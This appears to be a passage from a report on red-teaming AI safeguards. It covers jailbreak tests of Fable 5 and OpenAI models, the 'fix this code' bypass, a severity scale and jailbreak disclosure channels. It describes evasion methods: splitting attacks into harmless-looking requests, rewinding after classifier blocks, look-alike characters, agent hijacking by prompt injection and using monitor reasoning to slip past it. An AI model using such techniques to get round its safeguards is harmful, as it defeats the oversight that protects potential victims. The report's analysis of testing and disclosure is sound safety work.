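For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, creating ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) or compromising a target system. The tasks ranged from a few actions to long sessions. Anthropic chose tasks that two older, weaker models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete, so if an attacker failed, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

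A *task-specific* jailbreak completes one cyber task. Anthropic calls a jailbreak *universal* if it unblocks "most or all" cyber tasks, but gives no percentage, so its standard is looser than the ten out of ten required in the 2025 bounty. The company expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. Its stated aim was to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that the company would notice it before anyone used it at scale.

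These are the rounds that Anthropic reports in the card:

| Tester | Target | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5, final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days; unfinished at release | Open-ended, at the testers' discretion | Single answers within hours; later some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete ones |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | A completed task | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
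| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | A completed task | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | A completed short task | 5% of tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | A completed task | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Not stated; most outside firms had the Opus 4.8 variant | About 20 hours | Working ransomware | None |
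| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | A completed task | None, but uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, final launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | A harmful answer to a single request | 0% |

Anthropic states that UK AISI and the unnamed partner tested the final launch version of the safeguards, but doesn't say this of the other six. The private bounty and the automated attacker targeted Fable 5 itself, but it is unclear from the card whether the model's safeguards were in their final form by then.

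### What a bug bounty measures

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding flaws that meet set criteria. It draws on ideas the company's own staff might not have, and the company pays only for results. But participants can quit at any time, so if nobody wins, the target may be strong or people may have lost interest.

Gray Swan, a company that organizes red-teaming contests, ran both bounties with Anthropic. Participants attacked the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They could write its system prompt and add tools, including access to other companies' models, as long as the Claude model under test did all the key intellectual work. The two successful attacks targeted simpler tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, and both needed reframing or extra software tailored to the task.

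Anthropic believes that the 100,000 attempts correspond to "on the order of 1,000 hours", which became "over 1,000 hours" in the launch post. At 1,000 hours, that is 100 attempts an hour on average, or one every 36 seconds. This is too little time for a long, carefully planned attack, so either most attempts were quick prompts or the true number of hours was much higher.

Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 behind the same second-stage classifier that Fable 5 uses. Because a probe reads the activations of one particular model, Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8, using the same data as Fable 5's. The public bounty is therefore good evidence about the shared classifier but weaker evidence about Fable 5's complete defences. The private bounty used Fable 5 itself but drew only 2,000 submissions, because Anthropic restricted who could enter and ran it only briefly.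 It was also so difficult that Anthropic started paying participants by the hour, which was a sensible way to keep them interested and secure a known amount of work.

Participants in both bounties worked under two limits that a real attacker might not face. They had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation to just before a block and try something else.

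### Attackers who can rewind

Anthropic's automated attacker had both of these advantages. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and it tried to steer the target through one short task per run. When a classifier blocked it, it could go back or start again, and it could split the task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their ordinary safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5.

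This is the best like-for-like comparison in the card, and the drop is large. But many of the tasks were very simple, sometimes no more than encrypting files on a remote server. Someone who only wanted to do that could use Opus 4.8 instead, where the attacker in the test succeeded more than half the time. The extra safeguards are meant to prevent misuse of the abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks. Because Anthropic chose tasks that weaker models could usually do, its tests measured whether an attacker could get past the classifiers, not how much more harm the attacker could do afterwards.

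Red-teamers at Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI safeguards, got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, using custom software and many rounds of trial and error. They had developed the approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. Even without safeguards, Opus 4.8 rarely writes a working Firefox exploit, whereas the model underneath Fable 5 usually does. If the same approach worked on Fable 5, it could produce working exploits considerably more often, but it is unclear whether it would work because Fable 5 has a different probe.

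Trajectory Labs also spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches along the edge of what a classifier blocks. It produced some answers to single questions and limited progress on agentic tasks, but no universal jailbreak. Testers at 10a Labs, another outside firm, found that the classifiers responded not only to risky keywords but also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its parts appeared together. They spent twenty hours on a single ransomware task using established techniques, which is a fairly light test and adds little to the other results.

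### Old jailbreaks and new ones

The two testers who had the final launch version got very different results. The unnamed partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. UK AISI's red-teamers, who could revise their attack as they went, took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

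Both results can be true, because the partner's fixed list held only attacks that Anthropic could already have trained its classifiers to catch, whereas UK AISI's attack was adaptive. (0DIN, which keeps its own catalogue of jailbreaks, got 11 of them to work on Fable 5 after launch, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Its tests of Fable 5 ended early when Anthropic suspended access, so 11 is likely to be an undercount.)

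In about two more days, UK AISI extended its jailbreak to agentic work and sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. It could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack, but it was working on changes that might achieve this. The institute warned against using the time taken to judge Fable 5's relative robustness, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to an unfamiliar kind of test.

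The safeguards met Anthropic's expectation of holding up for several days if that means preventing complete, long attacks. They blocked single answers for only an afternoon. Preventing long attacks is more relevant to large-scale abuse, but an experienced hacker who is stuck on one step might need only a single good answer.

### What the tests left out

No round of testing combined the final safeguards, full automation, the ability to rewind and several weeks of expert effort. UK AISI came nearest, but its test was unfinished and its attack was still improving when Anthropic released the model, which made the results an awkward basis for a launch decision. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the findings in the institute's own words, but it could have waited another week or two for the final ones. Fable 5 went offline later in June because of a bypass reported after the launch, and it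 was back by July 1 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

All eight rounds were about cybersecurity. The card mentions a bug bounty among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, but its chapter on those risks mainly covers the model's capabilities. Outside researchers have since tested a wider range of subjects. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but more got through than the overall averages suggest.

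The tests were probably harsher than real life in one respect, because a real attacker who triggered the classifiers thousands of times might lose their account long before finding a way through. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. None of the rounds measured how quickly the company would notice an attack, so this monitoring, the last layer of defence, went largely untested even though Anthropic's stated aim depends on it.

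### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model says users could now ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. The classifiers still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, yet it reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch. A more accurate classifier makes this possible by separating harmless from harmful conversations better, so fewer harmless ones fall within the margin.

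Without a system prompt or the production classifiers, the underlying model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. Anthropic's standard system prompt for its chat app raised this to 99.53%, almost exactly Fable 5's level.

The company also rebuilt its automated attacker test. It removed two tasks, added seven, ran every model eight times and improved the checks for cheating. Anthropic ran Fable 5 again because these changes made the original 5% not comparable with the new results. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were about equally robust.

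This time the outside testers all attacked the new model itself, not an older one with similar safeguards. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests on tasks that each required an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. The recorded outside effort was much smaller than for Fable 5, mainly because the card's section on robustness testing lists no bug bounty. The section also lists no round by UK AISI, which had made the most progress against Fable 5's final safeguards.

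Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved only identifying and patching a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the attack into requests that each looked harmless. Six of the ten produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with help from a second, weaker model. In three of these, the weaker model assembled the exploit from generic material provided by Fable 5.1. In the fourth, which targeted the well-known Log4Shell flaw of 2021, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack.

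Anthropic does not treat these as serious failures, because it expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. That may be correct for vulnerabilities that have been public for years, but it is still only an expectation, and giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1's help would be an easy way to check it. The case also shows a limit of the earlier bounty rules, which required the tested model to do all the key intellectual work and so excluded attacks in which Fable 5 supplies the difficult parts and a less guarded model puts them together. A real attacker has no reason to follow that rule, and a task split this way is hard to detect for any classifier that sees only one conversation at a time.

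Anthropic soon used the wide margin outside the Fable line as well. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, describes cyber safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's, with a temporarily wider margin while the company works on false alarms. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, has the same division into two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company has also expanded the programmes through which organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A wide margin is therefore less of a problem for security teams, because those that the classifiers repeatedly block can ask for the version without them, but the vetting of applicants becomes a more important safeguard.

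## The bypass that took Fable 5 offline, and how jailbreaks are graded and reported

Three days after Claude Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using it. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, on a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Experts disagreed about how serious the finding was and whether it was a bypass at all. Anthropic responded with a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, and critics of the industry used the episode to argue that outsiders need better ways to report them.

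### From the launch to the return

Anthropic released the model on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat.

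The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night. It imposed *export controls*, which restrict who may receive a sensitive technology. Foreign nationals could no longer use either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The first error came at 9:59 p.m.

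The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

That figure covers only one technique and excludes adaptive attacks on the new classifier. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as a national security threat.

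### "Fix this code"

The fullest account of Amazon's research comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic sent her the paper privately and asked what she thought. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her. She also believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so other experts could not easily check her description.

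According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and added new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They tried two prompts on each of Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when told to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

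The second request gets much the same information as the first because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaw was. A good test of the repair also has to trigger the flaw in the original code, so it is close to a demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few known, minor vulnerabilities. On June 30 the company added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's own rules say Fable 5 should block exploit development. A short demonstration is much less than a finished attack tool, but writing one is harder to describe as ordinary maintenance than listing known bugs.

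### How serious was it?

Anthropic based its defence on a comparison with weaker models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. An attacker with access to any of these models would have gained nothing from the outputs in Amazon's report.

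But the comparison is better evidence about those outputs than about the technique. Known and planted flaws suit an experiment because researchers can check whether the model found them, but tests on them can't show what the same request would produce on difficult code with unknown flaws. If "fix this code" also worked on such code, an attacker might get vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post reports no trial on harder code.

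The government seems to have worried about the model behind the safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model could reproduce the examples, because the bypass was evidence that a much stronger model's safeguards were flawed.

Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, wrote on X on Saturday that the government had warned the company about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them after a fix. Anthropic had said on Friday that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The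 two accounts are partly compatible, because Anthropic may not have known what the officials meant when the 90-minute deadline began. It knew roughly by Friday night, when it had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed had prompted the order.

The conditions for the model's return were also unclear to outsiders. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarized a Wired report that officials wanted Anthropic to make Fable 5 impossible to jailbreak, which no developer knows how to do. If officials did set this condition, they later accepted much less, because when Anthropic announced the model's return, it warned that people would find more jailbreaks.

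Moussouris rejected the premise, arguing that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a model that helps them do so is working as intended. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reported that she found the technique easy. She didn't see this as a sign of a dangerous flaw, since the prompts worked precisely because they were defensive requests, and she predicted that any attempt to block them would make the model worse for defenders. Other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls, but they hadn't read the paper, so their support is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of how harmless the technique was.

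The policy Anthropic published in early July helps explain why the problem is difficult. It lists "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities" among the benign uses that Fable 5 should allow. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find is low-risk, although Fable 5 may still block it because of its wide safety margin. Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find is high-risk, and Fable 5 should block it. A request to fix a file could belong in any of these categories, depending on the file's flaws. A classifier that reads only the request would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. Reading the model's answer as well makes the task easier, but the classifier still needs information about what every other available model can do.

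Anthropic's fix had the kind of drawback that Moussouris had predicted. The company acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that such work was the daily work of defence, and that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos. If Anthropic is right that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration, the benefit is also hard to see, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked on difficult targets, as the government may have feared.

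By September Anthropic had moved towards Moussouris's position. Fable 5.1 lets users ask directly for vulnerabilities in source code, which is very close to the request Fable 5 refused in Amazon's test.

While the model was still offline, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the severity of the bypass "remains contested". The think tank's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for such cases. They would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and try it on models from across the industry. They would then judge how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agentic tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method.

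This would have been useful in June. An independent team could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and then tried "fix this code" on harder targets. Officials would still have had to decide how much risk to accept, but they would have known more about what the technique could do.

### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Shortly after the launch, a hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the Resilient Cyber newsletter, lists fictional stories and look-alike characters among the methods. Look-alike characters can hide a word from a filter while leaving it readable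 to a person.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. The strongest protections are separate classifiers, which keep running even when someone gets past a refusal. The company examined the published examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

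This is a reasonable answer for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, where classifiers are the main defence. It is less convincing for psychological manipulation, which is not one of the four subjects Fable 5's extra classifiers cover. The model's own refusals matter more there, and Anthropic conceded that users can wear them down. The fallback to Opus 4.8 may have caused some of the confusion about which model wrote the answers. Screenshots are poor evidence on this point, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

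Many people accepted the claim anyway. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed within days. 0DIN, which catalogues jailbreaks, blamed Pliny's viral post for the government's order, although Anthropic and Axios trace the order to Amazon's report. People were using "the Fable 5 jailbreak" to refer to Pliny's screenshots, Amazon's experiment and UK AISI's unfinished attack, even though these differed in method and in what they unlocked.

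### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In its June 30 post, Anthropic tried to separate such cases. A *minor* jailbreak gets a response that the classifiers would normally block but that is unlikely to do harm, because it falls within the safety margin. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and *universal* jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

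A few days later it published a more detailed draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
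|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The model does most of the work at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public already, or almost anyone could find it |

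Let g, b, w and d be the scores on the four axes, in the order of the table. The assessor adds them up and looks up the level L for the total:

L = level(g + b + w + d) if g > 0, and L = 0 if g = 0.

The final level F must satisfy L ≤ F ≤ 4, so the assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. The assessor might raise it, for example, because the flaw will take a long time to fix, because the jailbreak is dangerous when combined with other known ones, or because a single output is serious enough to require a response.

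The most important rule in the calculation is that a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new (g = 0) rates as informational, even if it is easy and public and works on everything. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

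Another of Anthropic's examples shows that a jailbreak's severity also depends on its date, because other tools improve. Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have had a high g and been severe. If a jailbroken model gave the same answer today, g would be 0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the level would drop to CJS-0 whatever the other three scores were.

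The example also shows why assessors need the power to raise a level. If the 2021 technique had worked only for Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, and if a trusted researcher had kept it secret, it would also have scored zero for discoverability. Its total score could then have been modest, even though Log4Shell was one of the most dangerous software flaws in years. Anthropic lists a new critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to go above the calculated level.

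Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 by Anthropic's measurements, because weaker models could do the same work. But if an assessor thought it could reach Mythos-level findings, g would be above zero and the other axes would count. Discoverability would be high, because the words "fix this code" have been in headlines around the world, and breadth might be high too. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have made clear where people disagreed, which is better than arguing about the word "jailbreak".

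If risk is measured against other available models, every company can give its own flaws a low score even if the combined risk has risen a great deal. When several companies release models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers already have. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when testers used a weaker model to help get exploits for old vulnerabilities out of Fable 5.1.

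Resilient Cyber points to a different gap. The axes leave out where the model is running, and the same jailbreak is much worse in an agent with control of a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter draws on the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. For years organizations used these scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although the basic score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision process that considers more context.

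The newsletter also recommends that a neutral body own the jailbreak scale, and suggests merging the scale with OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers a wider range of AI flaws and had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the choice, but the concern about companies writing the standard for their own products is sound. Anthropic presented the CJS scale as an early draft and asked for criticism.

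### Where to send a jailbreak

Amazon could call the White House about a serious jailbreak, but independent researchers usually have to rely on whatever channel the developer provides. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that these channels are inadequate. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers including OpenAI.

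In August 2026 they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers must apply to join. Accepted researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement and submit their findings without seeing the grading criteria. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal jailbreaks elsewhere without the company's consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

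If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the agreements may prevent a researcher who reports it to one company from warning the others. Moussouris has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 runs on the bug bounty platform HackerOne and has much looser rules. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected developers and publish their work after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber harms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of the pressure it faced after the export controls, since biological weapons are hardly a smaller risk than hacking. The timing makes that plausible, but another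 possible reason is that defenders often need technical details to protect their software, whereas publishing details of a biological weapon helps very few people defend themselves.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers the feedback tools built into its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form for reporting illegal content. Neither option let them describe the method behind a jailbreak or guaranteed a response. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only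 an automated reply.

Developers do have good reasons for secrecy. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it, criminals can use it immediately. A fix at one company doesn't protect the others, so publishing a jailbreak can remain dangerous for longer than publishing a flaw in a single program. The model's answers may also be hazardous, and repairing a classifier doesn't remove a weapon recipe that somebody has already posted online. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at any time, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period.

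Secrecy about how companies grade the reports is harder to justify. A developer that boasts of surviving outside tests has a reason to call a finding minor, and nobody else can check the decision if the criteria and the evidence are both confidential. Legal scholars have warned of another incentive, since a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company for negligence. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act.

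For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house. A researcher would send it a single report. Its staff would check the researcher's identity, grade the jailbreak against a common standard with outside specialists' help, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. The developers would then have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish and receive credit. The developers would also pay for the rewards. The clearing house would publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them.

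This approach follows that of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard and Northeastern released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to the center. Researchers can use it even if the developer has no reporting channel, but it can't make the developer respond.

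A complaint about Anthropic suggests that fixes also need checking. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December 5, describes a security researcher who worked with staff from Carnegie Mellon's CERT and in July set out seven ways to jailbreak language models. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market debut, the researcher tried one again and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer messages about it.

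This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do. But replaying the original prompt is the easiest retest, and an outside body could do it in minutes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not list retesting among the clearing house's tasks. Without retesting, the published figures for how quickly companies fix jailbreaks would depend on the companies' own claims to have fixed them.

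## Government testers and OpenAI's safeguards, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI had only a few days with Fable 5's final safeguards, but it has worked with OpenAI for much longer. It began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and has since tested newer models, often after OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses UK AISI found. CAISI, the US centre that later praised Fable 5's safeguards, has also tested OpenAI's products. The results cover more than a year of OpenAI's safeguards, but the subject and conditions of the tests changed too much for the numbers to form a consistent series.

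### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes attacked it. CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. The team found two new security vulnerabilities but at first believed that the product's other protections made them impossible to exploit.

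The team then combined the two vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which planted instructions take control of an agent. The complete attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. As in Microsoft's operations, the attack combined conventional software flaws with a weakness in the model. A team with only one kind of expertise might have dismissed the software flaws as harmless.

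UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would get OpenAI's systems to help with biological weapons. It attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product's software, correcting how it enforced its policies, and giving some classifiers more training. Some of the weaknesses were configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave the system without reaching the classifiers, so better classifiers would not have fixed them.

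Towards the end, a universal jailbreak needed sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many moderation flags while developing one. An ordinary user who did that would probably have lost their account. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. This is good evidence of improvement because the same testers attacked successive versions, but OpenAI didn't publish success rates or hours of work for each round, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

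### What privileged access adds

UK AISI had much more access than a customer would. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards, internal guidance on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" models without some of the usual guardrails. The testers could also read the *chain of thought* of OpenAI's safety monitors, the reasoning that a monitoring model writes out before it blocks or allows something. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests, including its system for banning accounts, and built special configurations when the testers needed them.

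This access makes an attack much more efficient. Someone who gets a refusal from the public product may not know whether it came from the model or a classifier, or what triggered it. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning knows which part of the prompt it flagged and can change that part. The written policy shows what is and isn't allowed, and a helpful-only model shows what the answer would look like if nothing blocked it.

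Testing the layers separately may help even more. Suppose a system has three layers, and each independently lets through one in 20 variations of a prompt. An attacker who can only see whether the whole attack worked would need 20³ = 8,000 random attempts on average. A tester who can work on one layer at a time would need about 20 for each, or 60 in total, if the changes that beat one layer don't spoil the attack on another. Real layers overlap and attackers don't guess at random, but the example shows why an outsider could need a very long time to achieve what a tester with privileged access can do in a few hours.

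The institute's results are therefore a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. They are more useful for finding weaknesses before a patient attacker does, especially if the developer can fix them quickly and the same testers can try to get around the fix.

Special configurations also bring risks. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during outside cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. One involved UK AISI, which had enabled internet access so that agents could find their own tools and had disabled the cyber classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability. That was a capability evaluation, but a red team that receives a model with its protections switched off has the same reason to contain it carefully.

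### GPT-5.5 and the fix that nobody outside could check

By the time of GPT-5.5, the institute was also testing safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI's defences included refusal training and a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flagged conversations about cybersecurity, then a second model classified the type of threat each answer might pose and blocked high-risk answers.

UK AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. That result is stricter than Anthropic's definition of universal, which is unblocking "most or all" tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report the number of queries.

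OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave UK AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards stopped the attack. The model's system card did not resolve the question. Trying the known attack on a correctly configured version should have taken far less time than developing the attack.

In other outside red-teaming campaigns for GPT-5.5, the final configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified. These results don't show whether UK AISI's jailbreak still worked or how long the institute would have needed to find another.

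### GPT-5.6 and a jailbreak in every round

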